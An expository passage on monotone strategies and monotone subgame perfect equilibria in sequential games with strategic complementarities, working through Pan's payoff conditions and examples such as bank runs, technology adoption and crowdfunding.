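# Monotone strategies in sequential games with strategic complementarities

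## What a monotone strategy is and what it rules out

In a sequential game, players decide one after another or in rounds, and those who decide later see what happened earlier. The game has strategic complementarities when a player's best reply rises or stays the same as the others choose higher actions. Crowdfunding is an example, because a project is worth backing only if enough other people back it. A mutual fund is another example when each investor wants to stay only if most of the others stay.

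Economists who analyse such games often assume that a player never responds to higher earlier actions with a lower action. A plan with this property is a monotone strategy. In 2024 Pan built an equilibrium concept on it, the "monotone subgame perfect Nash equilibrium", or monotone equilibrium for short. The assumption resembles complementarity but is not equivalent to it, and the difference already appears in a game with three players.

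### The stage game

In the stage game, all players simultaneously choose action 0 or 1, and each receives a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. Action 1 is the high action, such as backing a project or leaving money invested. Player 1's action is a₁ and their payoff is u₁. An outcome lists the players' actions in order, so in a three-player game (1,0,0) means that only player 1 took the high action. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, defines a Nash equilibrium as an outcome in which no player can gain by changing their own action while the others keep theirs.

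Here is a stage game for two players, numbered 2 and 3 because a player 1 joins them later:

- u₂ = a₂(2a₃ − 1)
- u₃ = a₃(2a₂ − 1)

A player who stays at 0 gets 0. A player who acts gets 1 if the other acts too, and loses 1 if the other does not. Each therefore wants to do whatever the other does, which gives two equilibria, (0,0) and (1,1), and both players prefer (1,1). (There is also an equilibrium in which each tosses a coin. Only plans without randomising matter from here on.)

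In their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) describe games in which a player's best response increases in the rivals' actions. These games commonly have several equilibria, including a largest and a smallest. If each player also benefits when the others choose higher actions, the largest equilibrium is the best for everybody and the smallest is the worst. The players' problem is then usually that they may get stuck in the smallest equilibrium, rather than that their interests clash. The theorems rest on more exact conditions, such as the single-crossing condition, under which a player who prefers action 1 to action 0 against some actions of the others still prefers it when the others choose higher actions.

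### Histories, strategies and subgame perfection

When players move in sequence, they can react to each other's earlier actions, so a description of their behavior has to include those reactions. A history is the record of all actions that players have taken and observed before a given move. A player's strategy specifies an action after every history at which that player might have to move.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that a strategy covers every history at which its player moves, even those that the player's own earlier choices make impossible, which is more than a plan would ordinarily include. Other players need this information because, when deciding whether to act, they have to consider what would follow if they did and if they didn't, even though only one of the two will happen.

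The textbook example is a firm deciding whether to enter a market that an incumbent has to itself. If the firm stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 5. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which leaves both with 0, or cooperate, which gives each of them 2. The pair "stay out; fight if entry occurs" is a Nash equilibrium. Given the threat, the firm does best to stay out, and since it never enters, the incumbent loses nothing by threatening to fight. But the threat is not credible, because if the firm did enter, the incumbent would rather cooperate.

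Subgame perfect equilibrium deals with this. A strategy profile (one strategy for each player) is subgame perfect if no player can gain by deviating after any history, whether or not play reaches it. Osborne credits the idea to Selten's 1965 work. The entry game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the firm enters and the incumbent cooperates.

In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, only one player moves after each history. In the games considered here, several players can move at once within a period, each knowing everything from earlier periods but not what the others are currently doing. These are called games with almost perfect information. The definition carries over with little change. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) also tests whether a player can improve their payoff in a subgame by a unilateral change of strategy. But the players who move together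 after a history are now playing a small game among themselves, and all the difficulties with monotone strategies arise because that game can have more than one equilibrium.

### Two ways to put a stage game in sequence

In an order-of-moves game, each player moves exactly once, in an assigned period, after seeing all moves from earlier periods. Players assigned to the same period move simultaneously. Pan calls this the asynchronous game.

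Suppose players 2 and 3 from above play this game, with player 2 moving in period 1 and player 3 in period 2. Player 3 sees player 2's action and does best by copying it. Knowing this, player 2 acts, because acting yields a payoff of 1 and not acting yields 0. The equilibrium (0,0), which was stable when the two moved simultaneously, therefore disappears.

In a commitment game (Pan's synchronous game), all players are present in every round. In each round before the last, a player may irrevocably commit to the high action, 1, or wait, and everyone then sees who has committed. Players cannot commit to 0. In the last round, those who have not committed choose between 0 and 1. Payoffs depend only on the final actions.

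With two rounds, players 2 and 3 again end up at (1,1). Suppose they were heading for (0,0), with nobody committing in round 1. If player 2 committed instead, player 3 would earn 1 by joining and 0 by staying out, and so would join. Player 2's payoff would rise from 0 to 1, so (0,0) cannot be a subgame perfect outcome. This argument doesn't rely on threats or assume that strategies are monotone.

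Pan also calls the commitment game a "monotone game", a name that goes back to *Monotone games with positive spillovers* (Gale, 2001), which studies infinitely repeated play of a stage game in which players may never lower their actions over time. The word is misleading here because it describes a rule about each player's own actions, not how players respond to each other. A player in a commitment game can plan to commit in round 2 only if nobody committed in round 1. This plan obeys Gale's constraint, since the player's own action never falls, but it responds to more commitment by others with less commitment.

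### Monotone strategies and monotone equilibrium

One history is higher than another if every recorded action in it is at least as high and at least one is higher. A strategy is monotone if it never answers a higher history with a lower action. With only two actions, 0 and 1, this means that a strategy that plays 1 after some history must also play 1 after every higher history.

Suppose a player has seen one earlier action. There are four possible strategies: always 0, always 1, copy, and do the opposite. Only "do the opposite" fails the test. A player who has seen two earlier actions can face four histories and so has sixteen strategies, of which six are monotone:

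- never act
- always act
- copy the first player
- copy the second player
- act if both did
- act if at least one did

With three observed actions, 20 of the 256 plans are monotone. The restriction quickly becomes severe, at least by the number of plans it rules out, though many of those are plans nobody would think of using.

A monotone strategy may respond little to history. A player who ignores history altogether has a monotone strategy, and so does one who acts only after everyone else has acted. The definition also places no restriction on how a player's choices differ between histories that cannot be ranked, so a player may act after seeing (1,0) but not after seeing (0,1).

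Monotone strategies exclude the plan "act only if nobody else has", which makes sense in a game where one contribution is enough for everybody. Such a game does not have strategic complementarities, and restricting players to monotone strategies would rule out optimal behaviour. In a game that does have them, the hope is that the restriction excludes only odd plans.

A monotone equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which every strategy is monotone. No player can gain by deviating to any other strategy, monotone or not. Requiring monotonicity therefore adds no new equilibria and only rules out subgame perfect equilibria in which some strategy is not monotone.

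(The phrase has an older and busier life elsewhere. In games where players hold private information, a "monotone equilibrium" is usually one in which a player's action rises with the player's own private signal, or type. That is the sense in Mensch (2016), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Games*, which is about dynamic games, and in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2025). Results about equilibria that are monotone in types do not transfer to strategies that are monotone in histories.)

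Pan uses the concept to study how much high action an organiser can guarantee by choosing the number of commitment rounds or who moves in which period, assuming the players settle on the worst available equilibrium. The motivating cases are crowdfunding and fund management. Pan's central result, for two actions and under conditions on the payoffs, is that a given number of commitment rounds guarantees the same outcome as the best way of spreading the players over that number of periods.

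A guarantee about the worst equilibrium requires a least equilibrium outcome, one in which every player's action is no higher than in any other equilibrium outcome. Subgame perfect equilibria do not always have a least outcome.

### A leader and two followers

Now let player 1 join the other two, in an example that Pan uses to argue for the restriction. The payoffs are:

- u₁ = a₁ + a₂ + a₃
- u₂ = a₂(2a₃ − 1)
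- u₃ = a₃(2a₂ − 1)

Player 1 prefers high actions, including player 1's own. Whatever the others do, choosing 1 instead of 0 adds exactly 1 to player 1's payoff, so 0 is a dominated action in the stage game. Players 2 and 3 are the same pair as before, and their payoffs don't depend on a₁. The stage game therefore has two equilibria, (1,0,0) and (1,1,1).

Make it an order-of-moves game with two periods. Player 1 moves first. Players 2 and 3 see the choice and then move together.

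The followers can face two histories, one in which player 1 chose 0 and one in which player 1 chose 1. After either history they face the same game, which has two equilibria, (0,0) and (1,1). Subgame perfection requires them to play one of these equilibria after each history, but not necessarily the same one. This allows four combinations, and in each of them player 1 chooses whichever of 0 and 1 gives the higher payoff.

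| Followers' reply to 0 | Followers' reply to 1 | Player 1's payoff from 0 | Player 1's payoff from 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 1 | (1,0,0) |
| (0,0) | (1,1) | 0 | 3 | (1,1,1) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | 2 | 3 | (1,1,1) |
| (1,1) | (0,0) | 2 | 1 | (0,1,1) |

In the last row the followers reward player 1 for choosing 0 and punish player 1 for choosing 1. Player 1 therefore chooses 0, the dominated action, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. The outcome (0,1,1) is not an equilibrium of the stage game, because player 1 could switch to 1 and get 3 if the others stayed at 1. It can be sustained in the sequential game because the others would change their actions if player 1 switched.

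This threat differs from the incumbent's, because the incumbent would want to back out of the fight once the entrant had entered. After player 1 chooses 1, a follower who acts while the other stays at 0 loses 1, so each follower's 0 is a best reply to the other's 0. Every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' after every history, reached or not, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

Monotonicity rules out the last row. The history in which player 1 chose 1 is higher than the one in which player 1 chose 0, but in that row both followers answer the higher history with the lower action. The other three rows are all monotone, and their outcomes are (1,0,0) and (1,1,1), the two equilibria of the stage game.

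The bad row can survive even if the followers' payoffs depend on what player 1 does. Suppose player 1's high action raises a follower's return from acting by some amount e, so that u₂ = a₂(2a₃ − 1 + e·a₁), and likewise for player 3. After player 1 chooses 1, two followers who both act earn 1 + e each, but a follower who acts alone earns −1 + e, which is negative if e is below 1. So (0,0) is still an equilibrium between them after the higher history, and the threat still works. Only when e exceeds 1 is acting each follower's best choice whatever the other does, and then subgame perfection alone rules out the bad row. Even strict complementarity between leader and followers therefore rules out the bad row only if it is strong enough to outweigh the followers' need to coordinate with each other.

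The threat also has a limit. If player 1 valued their own high action at c instead of 1, they would get 2 by playing low and c by playing high, so the followers could keep player 1 at the low action for any c below 2.

The equilibrium that monotonicity rules out looks like extortion from player 1's side, but all three players are better off in it than in one that monotonicity keeps. The players get 2, 1 and 1 at (0,1,1), which is ruled out, and 1, 0 and 0 at (1,0,0), which is kept. So the restriction can't be justified as protecting the players from inefficient outcomes.

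The monotonicity assumption does let the organiser identify a lowest outcome. Without it, the possible outcomes are (1,0,0), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1), and none is lowest, because player 1's action is lowest at (0,1,1) and the followers' actions are lowest at (1,0,0). Under the assumption, the lowest outcome is (1,0,0), so the organiser can say that at least player 1 will take the high action. This makes the analysis more tractable, which is a reason to check whether the assumption is justified on other grounds.

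Applied work does not always restrict attention to monotone strategies. In their survey, Vives and Vravosinos discuss two firms setting prices for goods that are worth more to a buyer when the buyer's neighbours own the same one. Once the firms have set prices, the buyers are in the position of players 2 and 3, with several equilibria open to them. To analyse the firms' behaviour, Vives and Vravosinos suggest checking whether a firm could profit by deviating if it expects the buyers to move to the equilibrium that is worst for that firm. This test does not restrict the direction of the buyers' response, so a firm might lose customers by cutting its price, as in the last row of the table. A monotone restriction would rule out that response if price cuts counted as the higher action.

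If rational play means subgame perfection, removing (0,1,1) requires an added assumption, because the table has a row for it. The question is harder if rational play means something more. Osborne offers two ways to understand what a strategy specifies after a history that nobody expects to reach. It may be what the player would do if somebody got there by mistake, or what the others have worked out by reasoning about the player's best choices. Reasoning doesn't tell player 1 what the followers will do, because their small game has two equilibria. Occasional mistakes don't obviously help either. If player 1 sometimes chose 1 by mistake, the followers would drop to (0,0), and player 1 would learn that the threat was real.

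Ruling out the last row requires a further assumption about players 2 and 3. Perhaps two people who would both do better at (1,1) would not give it up because of a stranger's harmless choice. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how people coordinate, and a paper that imposes monotone strategies should defend it.

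## Ordering histories and checking the payoffs

Before arguing that players use monotone strategies, a modeller needs to decide what counts as a higher history and then check whether the payoffs have the properties that the known results require. The check is tedious but needs only a payoff table, and quite a few games that look like coordination problems fail it.

### From actions to histories

To order histories, the modeller first has to decide which actions count as high. Vives and Vravosinos note that many games lack strategic complementarities if a natural order on actions is part of the game's description, but far more have them if the modeller can choose the order. In their example, two firms choose quantities, and each firm's best quantity falls as the other's rises, which is the opposite of complementarity. But if the modeller measures firm 2's action by how little it produces,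 each firm's best reply rises with the other's action.

This relabelling doesn't extend to three firms. Whichever firms' actions the modeller relabels, at least two firms will have their actions ordered in the same direction, and each of those two will still lower its action when the other raises its own.

Vives and Vravosinos add that most games can be made into games of strategic complementarities if the order can be chosen after seeing the equilibria, though they don't find this very useful in practice. A paper that imposes monotone strategies should therefore fix the order on economic grounds before solving the game. Flipping every player's labels at once doesn't change which strategies are monotone, because "never answer higher with lower" and "never answer lower with higher" are the same rule. Flipping only one player's labels does change which strategies are monotone, since it turns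 "copy the leader" into "do the opposite".

The order on histories then compares them position by position, so it leaves pairs such as (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) unranked. Unranked pairs soon become the majority. With n observed actions there are 2ⁿ histories, and the order ranks 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs of them, because each position in a ranked pair shows 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 1, and the 2ⁿ pairs of identical histories are excluded. The order ranks 5 of the 6 pairs after two observed actions, 19 of 28 after three, and 58,025 of 523,776 (about 11%) after ten.

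In a commitment game, the history also shows when each player committed. *On the Equivalence of Synchronous Coordination Game and Asynchronous Coordination Design* (Pan, 2024) defines a history as the list of everyone's actions in all earlier rounds, and ranks only histories of the same length. Suppose player 2 has reached round 3. Player 1's recorded actions are (1,1) if player 1 committed in round 1 and (0,1) if player 1 committed in round 2, so the earlier commitment gives the higher history. A plan to join after the late commitment but not after the early one is therefore not monotone, even though the payoffs depend only on final actions and are the same in both cases.

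Pan also considers letting players pledge action 0. This third option requires another choice of order, and Pan places waiting between the two pledges. With that order, pledging 0 never helps a player whose opponents use monotone strategies. Waiting leaves a higher record than pledging 0 does, so the opponents' actions are at least as high, and the player can still choose 0 at the end.

### When players see only totals

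Contributors to a campaign often see how many people have joined, but not who. The effect on the game depends on whether the modeller restricts what players see or only how histories are compared.

Suppose players still see every individual action, and the modeller ranks histories by the number of 1s. Then (0,1,1) ranks above (1,0,0), whereas the position-by-position order doesn't rank the two. With three observed actions, ranking by totals reduces the number of monotone plans from 20 to 17 by excluding "copy player 1", "copy player 2" and "copy player 3". Those plans are sensible for someone whose payoff depends on one particular person, such as a supplier who cares about only one customer.

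A different problem arises if players see only the total. Suppose a fourth player has payoff a₄(2a₁ − 1), and so wants to match player 1, but sees only how many of players 1, 2 and 3 have acted. After a total of 1, the fourth player may believe that player 1 acted, and join. After a total of 2, the fourth player may believe that players 2 and 3 acted, and stay out. Both choices are optimal given these beliefs, but the fourth player's action falls as the total rises. Complementarity in the payoffs doesn't prevent this. Subgame perfection also no longer determines which choices are credible, because the fourth player doesn't know which history has occurred. Pan's results assume that every player sees everything from earlier periods.

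### Three conditions on the payoffs

Fix a player i. Let L and H be two possible lists of the other players' actions, with H higher than L. Write uᵢ(1,H) for player i's payoff from acting when the others play H, and u*ᵢ(H) for the larger of uᵢ(1,H) and uᵢ(0,H), which is the best the player can get against H. Pan asks for three things, for every player and every such L and H:

- Single-crossing: if uᵢ(1,L) ≥ uᵢ(0,L), then uᵢ(1,H) ≥ uᵢ(0,H). The same must hold with strict inequalities.
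- Common interests: u*ᵢ(H) ≥ u*ᵢ(L). If 0 is a best reply to L and 1 is a best reply to H, the inequality must be strict.
- Deviation-proofness: if uᵢ(1,H) ≥ uᵢ(0,L), then uᵢ(1,H) ≥ uᵢ(0,H). The same must hold with strict inequalities.

Single-crossing means that a player who wants to act when the others' actions are low still wants to act when they are high. Under common interests, a player who responds optimally is never worse off when the others act higher. Deviation-proofness is the least intuitive of the three conditions and is easier to understand in contrapositive form. If a player would rather stay out when the others' actions are high, then acting while they are high must also be worse for that player than staying out while they are low. Otherwise the player might act against their own immediate interest to get the others to act higher.

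Pan uses all three to prove that every monotone equilibrium outcome of an order-of-moves game is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so having the players move in sequence creates no new outcomes. For two periods, the proof considers a player who moves in period 1. Let R₀ be what the others end up doing if this player chooses 0, and R₁ what they end up doing if the player chooses 1. Because strategies are monotone, R₁ is at least as high as R₀.

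If the player chooses 1 in equilibrium, then u(1,R₁) ≥ u(0,R₀). Deviation-proofness then gives u(1,R₁) ≥ u(0,R₁), so the player would not prefer 0 if the others stayed at R₁.

Now suppose the player chooses 0 but would prefer 1 if the others stayed at R₀. By single-crossing, the player also prefers 1 against R₁. The best payoffs against R₁ and R₀ are therefore u(1,R₁) and u(1,R₀), and by common interests u(1,R₁) ≥ u(1,R₀). Since u(1,R₀) > u(0,R₀), the player would have done better by choosing 1 in the sequential game, another contradiction.

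This argument does not apply to the threat against the leader in the previous section's three-player example because R₁ is lower than R₀ there. The following examples have monotone strategies and instead violate one of the payoff conditions.

### When the others' high actions hurt

The leader moves first, and the two followers then respond simultaneously. The followers still want to match each other, but the leader's payoff is now u₁ = 0.5a₁ − a₂ − a₃. The leader might be a firm that earns 0.5 from launching a product and loses 1 for each rival that enters the market, while the rivals find entry worthwhile only if both enter. For any given entry decisions by the rivals, the leader still earns 0.5 more by launching, so not launching (a₁ = 0) is a dominated action.

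| Followers' reply to 0 | Followers' reply to 1 | Leader's payoff from 0 | Leader's payoff from 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | (1,0,0) |
| (0,0) | (1,1) | 0 | −1.5 | (0,0,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | −2 | −1.5 | (1,1,1) |
| (1,1) | (0,0) | −2 | 0.5 | (1,0,0) |

In the second row, the rivals enter if the leader launches and stay out otherwise. This plan is monotone, and it keeps the leader at the dominated action. The outcome (0,0,0) is not a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Only the last row breaks monotonicity, and its outcome already appears in the first row, so requiring monotonicity removes no outcome.

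The leader's payoff satisfies single-crossing and deviation-proofness, because acting is always better. Common interests fails, since the leader's best payoff falls from 0.5 to −1.5 when both followers act. Whether monotonicity excludes a threat therefore depends on which follower actions hurt the leader. Followers who can punish only by withholding high actions need a decreasing plan to deter a high action, and monotonicity rules out such plans. An increasing plan is enough to deter it when the followers' high actions hurt the leader.

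Flipping all the labels doesn't help. When 1 means "do not launch" and "do not enter", the leader gains from the others' high actions and common interests holds, but deviation-proofness fails. The leader gets 0 when everybody chooses 1, which is more than the −1.5 it gets when everybody chooses 0 but less than the 0.5 it gets from choosing 0 while the others choose 1.

Pan gives a different example of what goes wrong without common interests (Example 4), but it does not work as printed. The payoffs are u₁ = (1 − a₁)[2(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃) − 1], u₂ = a₂(2a₁ − 1) and u₃ = a₃(2a₁ − 1). Pan states that no two-period order of moves guarantees that everybody acts, but the order in which player 2 moves first and players 1 and 3 then move simultaneously does. Once player 2 has acted, player 1 gets −1 from staying out and 0 from acting, so player 1 acts, and player 3 therefore acts too. Player 2 earns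 1 by acting and 0 by staying out, so everybody acts in every equilibrium. Common interests does fail in this game, since player 1 prefers the equilibrium in which nobody acts, but the failure does not have the consequence Pan states.

### Ties

The strict part of common interests looks like housekeeping, but without it there may be no lowest outcome. (Pan prints it with a function f that the paper never defines; u*ᵢ is the only reading that makes sense.) Suppose player 1 moves first and players 2, 3 and 4 reply together. Player 2 wants to copy player 1, with u₂ = a₂(2a₁ − 1). Players 3 and 4 want to match each other, like the two followers. Player 1's payoffs are:

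| Player 2 | Players 3 and 4 | Player 1 stays out | Player 1 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not both in | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | not both in | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | both in | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | both in | 0.5 | 1 |

If players 3 and 4 always stay out, player 1 acts, player 2 follows, and player 1 earns 1, so the outcome is (1,1,0,0). If players 3 and 4 always act, player 1 earns 1 either way and can stay out, so the outcome is (0,0,1,1). All the strategies are monotone. Neither outcome is lower than the other, and (0,0,0,0) is not an equilibrium outcome because player 1 can always secure 1 by acting. There is therefore no lowest equilibrium outcome from which an organiser could learn who will act at a minimum.

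The problem comes from the tie between the payoffs of 1 in the third and last rows. Raising the last payoff to 1.1 makes player 1 always act, eliminates (0,0,1,1), and leaves (1,1,0,0) as the lowest outcome. Pan's illustration uses eight players. It also violates the strict part of single-crossing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tie.

### Committing to a bad action in order to be followed

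Pan's Example 6 is a two-player game in which only deviation-proofness fails. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

Player 1 does better with 0 in both columns. Player 2 does best by copying player 1. The only equilibrium of the stage game is therefore (0,0), where each gets 1.

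Let player 1 move first. After 0, player 2 chooses 0 and player 1 gets 1. After 1, player 2 chooses 1 and player 1 gets 2. So player 1 chooses the dominated action, and both players gain. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and copying is a monotone strategy, so the result does not come from restricting players to monotone strategies. The two-round commitment game has the same outcome because player 1 pledges in round 1. If player 2 moves first, however, player 1 will choose 0 regardless, and the outcome is (0,0).

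In terms of the condition, player 1 gets 2 if both players act, which is more than the 1 from both staying out but less than the 3 from staying out while the other acts. The same incentives arise in price leadership, where a firm that would undercut any fixed price of its rival may still raise its own price first if it expects the rival to follow. This outcome is plausible and both firms like it, but it is not a stage-game equilibrium, so a theorem that starts from the set of those equilibria will miss it.

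### Free-riding inside a game of complementarities

With two such players the restriction itself can fail. In Pan's Example 7 the payoffs are:

- u₁ = 2a₃ − a₁
- u₂ = 2a₃ − a₂
- u₃ = a₃(2·max(a₁,a₂) − 1)

Player 3 wants to act if at least one of the others does. Players 1 and 2 each gain 2 if player 3 acts and lose 1 if they act. All three payoffs satisfy single-crossing and common interests, so by the usual test this is a game of strategic complementarities. The only equilibrium of the stage game is (0,0,0).

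Pan studies the game over two periods. If it instead runs over three, with the players moving in the order 1, 2, 3, player 3 acts after every history except (0,0). If player 1 stayed out, player 2 gets 2 − 1 = 1 from acting, because player 3 then acts too, and 0 from staying out. If player 1 acted, player 3 will act regardless, so player 2 gets 1 from acting and 2 from staying out. Player 2 therefore acts if and only if player 1 did not. Knowing this, player 1 stays out and gets 2 instead of 1.

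Each of these choices is strictly best, so the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium. In it, player 2 answers the higher history with the lower action, so no monotone equilibrium exists. A paper that assumed monotone strategies here would describe equilibria that the game doesn't have. The same replies are optimal whenever the cost of acting lies between 0 and 2.

Other ways of ordering the moves give monotone equilibria, but the results vary a good deal:

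| Order of moves | Monotone equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|
| All together | (0,0,0) |
| 3, then 1 and 2 together | (0,0,0) |
| 1, then 2 and 3 together | (1,0,1) |
| 2, then 1 and 3 together | (0,1,1) |
| 1 and 2 together, then 3 | (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) |
| 1, then 2, then 3 | none |

When players 1 and 2 move simultaneously, each hopes the other will act, and neither of the two outcomes is the lowest. Their payoffs pass every test for complementarity, but the prospect of bringing in player 3 makes their actions substitutes. Both players' payoffs violate deviation-proofness, because each player gets 1 from acting when others act, 2 from staying out when others act, and 0 from staying out when nobody acts.

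### Running the check

With n players, each player's table has 2ⁿ⁻¹ rows, one for each combination of the others' actions, and two columns, for acting and staying out.

1. Fix which action is high for each player, without looking at the equilibria.
2. Write down what each player sees before moving. If anyone sees less than the full record, results that assume full observation do not apply.
3. Mark the better action in every row. For single-crossing, the mark must never change from 1 to 0 when one other player moves from 0 to 1. Moving one player at a time is enough, because longer comparisons follow from the short ones.
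4. Write down the larger payoff in every row. For common interests, it must not fall when one other player moves up, and it must rise where the mark changes from 0 to 1.
5. For deviation-proofness, take each row marked 0 and compare the payoff from acting in that row with the payoff from staying out in every lower row. The first number must be the smaller one each time. Here neighbouring rows are not enough.
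6. Look at exact ties separately, and ask whether a small change in the payoffs would remove them.

There are shortcuts. Deviation-proofness can fail only if a player who stays out benefits from the others' acting, so the modeller can skip step 5 for anyone whose payoff from staying out never rises. Pan also notes a simple case: if staying out always pays 0, it is enough that the payoff from acting never falls as more of the others act and never equals 0. (Pan presents this as an exact equivalence, but it asks for slightly more than necessary. The payoff from acting may fall from −1 to −2 without harm.)

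For the main results on commitment games, Pan also assumes that nobody has a dominant action, so each player strictly prefers 1 when all the others choose 1 and strictly prefers 0 when all the others choose 0. The second condition appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it requires each player to prefer everyone choosing 0 to everyone choosing 1, which contradicts common interests. Pan's version for order-of-moves games has the right form.

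A game that fails a condition may still have equilibria in monotone strategies, but the modeller can't cite the theorems to show this and has to work out the equilibria directly, usually by reasoning back from the last mover.

### Adoption, bank withdrawals and public goods

The simplest form of technology adoption satisfies the payoff conditions. Suppose a firm that keeps its old system earns 0, and an adopter earns 2 for each other adopter minus a cost of 3. With four firms, an adopter earns −3, −1, 1 or 3 when zero, one, two or three others adopt, so the payoff from adopting rises with the number of other adopters and is never 0.

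Common interests is harder to satisfy when the old system also needs users. Suppose there are three firms, and each gets 1 from the old system, or 1.5 from the new one, for every other firm using the same system. As the others switch one by one, a firm's best payoff goes from 2 to 1.5 to 3, so common interests fails. If the firms move one after another, backward induction still gives a single equilibrium, in which all three adopt the new system and every strategy is monotone.

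Bank withdrawals are harder to judge. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) explains the standard model of runs, and the lecture notes *Bank Runs* work through Diamond's numerical example. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. Its investments are worth 2 per unit if it holds them to the end, and depositors who wait share what is left. A quarter of the depositors need their money early, and the others can choose when to withdraw.

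| Share withdrawing early | Withdrawing pays | Waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.813 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| 60% | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| 75% | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.00 on average | 0 |

The last row follows from the rule that the bank pays out in full until its money is gone. Goldstein and Pauzner explain in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* that if everybody runs, each depositor gets the promised amount with probability one divided by that amount.

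Waiting has to be the high action. If withdrawing were the high action, a depositor's best payoff would fall from 1.813 to 1.00 as others took higher actions. With waiting as the high action, common interests holds. Single-crossing also holds, because waiting is better than withdrawing only when fewer than about 56% withdraw.

Goldstein and Pauzner stress that a stronger form of complementarity is missing. The incentive to withdraw is greatest when withdrawals just exhaust the bank, at about 78% in this example, and smaller in a full run because many of those who run get nothing. They call this one-sided complementarity. Single-crossing still holds, but deviation-proofness fails. When 60% withdraw, waiting pays 1.16, which is more than the 1.00 from joining a full run but less than the 1.28 from withdrawing. A large depositor might therefore stay in against their immediate interest to keep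 others in. The problem arises when between about 56% and 64% withdraw. Risk aversion would widen this range by making the gamble of a full run worth less. The problem would disappear if withdrawing always paid 1.28.

For public goods, whether the conditions hold depends on how many contributions the project needs. Suppose the good is worth 1 to everyone, whether or not they contribute, and a contribution costs 0.6. If one contribution is enough, single-crossing fails, as explained earlier, because contributing yields 0.4, while not contributing yields 0 if nobody else contributes and 1 if somebody does. Two players moving in turn then have no monotone equilibrium. If the project needs two contributions from three players, the last mover contributes after seeing exactly one contribution but not after seeing none or two, so single-crossing fails again. If everyone must contribute, contributing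 yields 0.4 when all the others contribute and −0.6 otherwise, and all three conditions hold.

A crowdfunding campaign whose product goes only to backers satisfies the payoff conditions, apart from a tie. If the platform refunds failed campaigns in full, backing a project that misses its target gives a payoff of 0, the same as not backing it. A small cost of pledging removes the tie. But the conditions fail if the campaign funds something that outsiders also enjoy, such as a park, because someone who sees that it has already reached its target has no selfish reason to give.

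## What monotone comparative statics does and does not imply

Monotone comparative statics studies when an optimal choice rises as some feature of the environment rises. In a sequential game, that feature is the history. Under single-crossing, the set of best replies rises with the history, but the theorems often don't determine which best reply a player chooses. Passing the payoff checks is therefore often not enough to show that optimal players will use monotone strategies. The theorems leave much more undetermined when several players move simultaneously.

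### Lattices and payoff conditions

The theory involves comparing choices that have no ranking, such as the lists (1,0,0) and (0,1,1). The join of two lists is the lowest list that is at least as high as both, and their meet is the highest list that is no higher than either. For lists of actions, the join takes the larger entry in each position and the meet takes the smaller, so the join here is (1,1,1) and the meet is (0,0,0). A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair has a join and a meet. A sublattice is a subset of a lattice that contains the join and meet of every pair of its members. Among the outcomes of a two-player game, {(0,0),(1,1)} is a sublattice, but {(1,0),(0,1)} is not because it lacks the join (1,1) and the meet (0,0).

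Increasing differences is a stronger condition than single-crossing. It requires that the gain from choosing a higher action instead of a lower one never shrinks as the others choose higher actions, whereas single-crossing restricts only the sign of that gain. The bank-run example satisfies single-crossing but not increasing differences. Waiting is worse than withdrawing both in a full run and when withdrawals just exhaust the bank, but the loss from waiting is larger in the second case, even though more of the other depositors are waiting.

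Single-crossing is easier to satisfy, but Vives and Vravosinos warn that adding payoffs together can break it. Suppose a player doesn't know which of two situations applies. In one, the gain from acting is 2 when the others act low and 1 when they act high. In the other, it is −1 and −3. The sign never changes within either situation, so both satisfy single-crossing. At even odds, though, the expected gain is 0.5 when the others act low and −1 when they act high, which violates single-crossing.

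Supermodularity is the corresponding condition for a player who chooses several things at once, such as an output level and a research budget. A payoff f is supermodular if f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x ∧ y) + f(x ∨ y) for all x and y, where x ∧ y is their meet and x ∨ y is their join. Roughly, the gain from raising both choices together is at least the sum of the gains from raising each alone. Quasisupermodularity restricts only the signs of payoff differences. If x is at least as good as the meet, then the join must be at least as good as y, and the same holds with strict preference. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, explain why the theory needs a condition of this kind as well as single-crossing. Single-crossing pushes each choice up directly when the environment changes, and quasisupermodularity ensures that the choices then push each other up.

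When a player chooses once between 0 and 1, both supermodularity conditions hold automatically, because any two actions are ranked and so their meet and join are the actions themselves. In the games considered so far, single-crossing is therefore the only condition to check for a player's own best replies.

### Topkis and Milgrom–Shannon

A player can have several best replies, so the theorems need a definition of when a set of best replies rises. The usual one is the strong set order, in which set B is above set A if, for any a in A and b in B, their meet lies in A and their join lies in B. For a one-dimensional choice, this means that if some a in A exceeds some b in B, both sets contain both a and b.

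Topkis's 1978 paper *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* gave general conditions under which optimal solutions rise with a parameter. (Minimising a submodular function is the same as maximising its negative, which is supermodular.) The version of Topkis's theorem that economists usually cite assumes that the payoff is supermodular in the player's own choices and has increasing differences between those choices and the parameter. The set of best choices then rises in the strong set order as the parameter rises.

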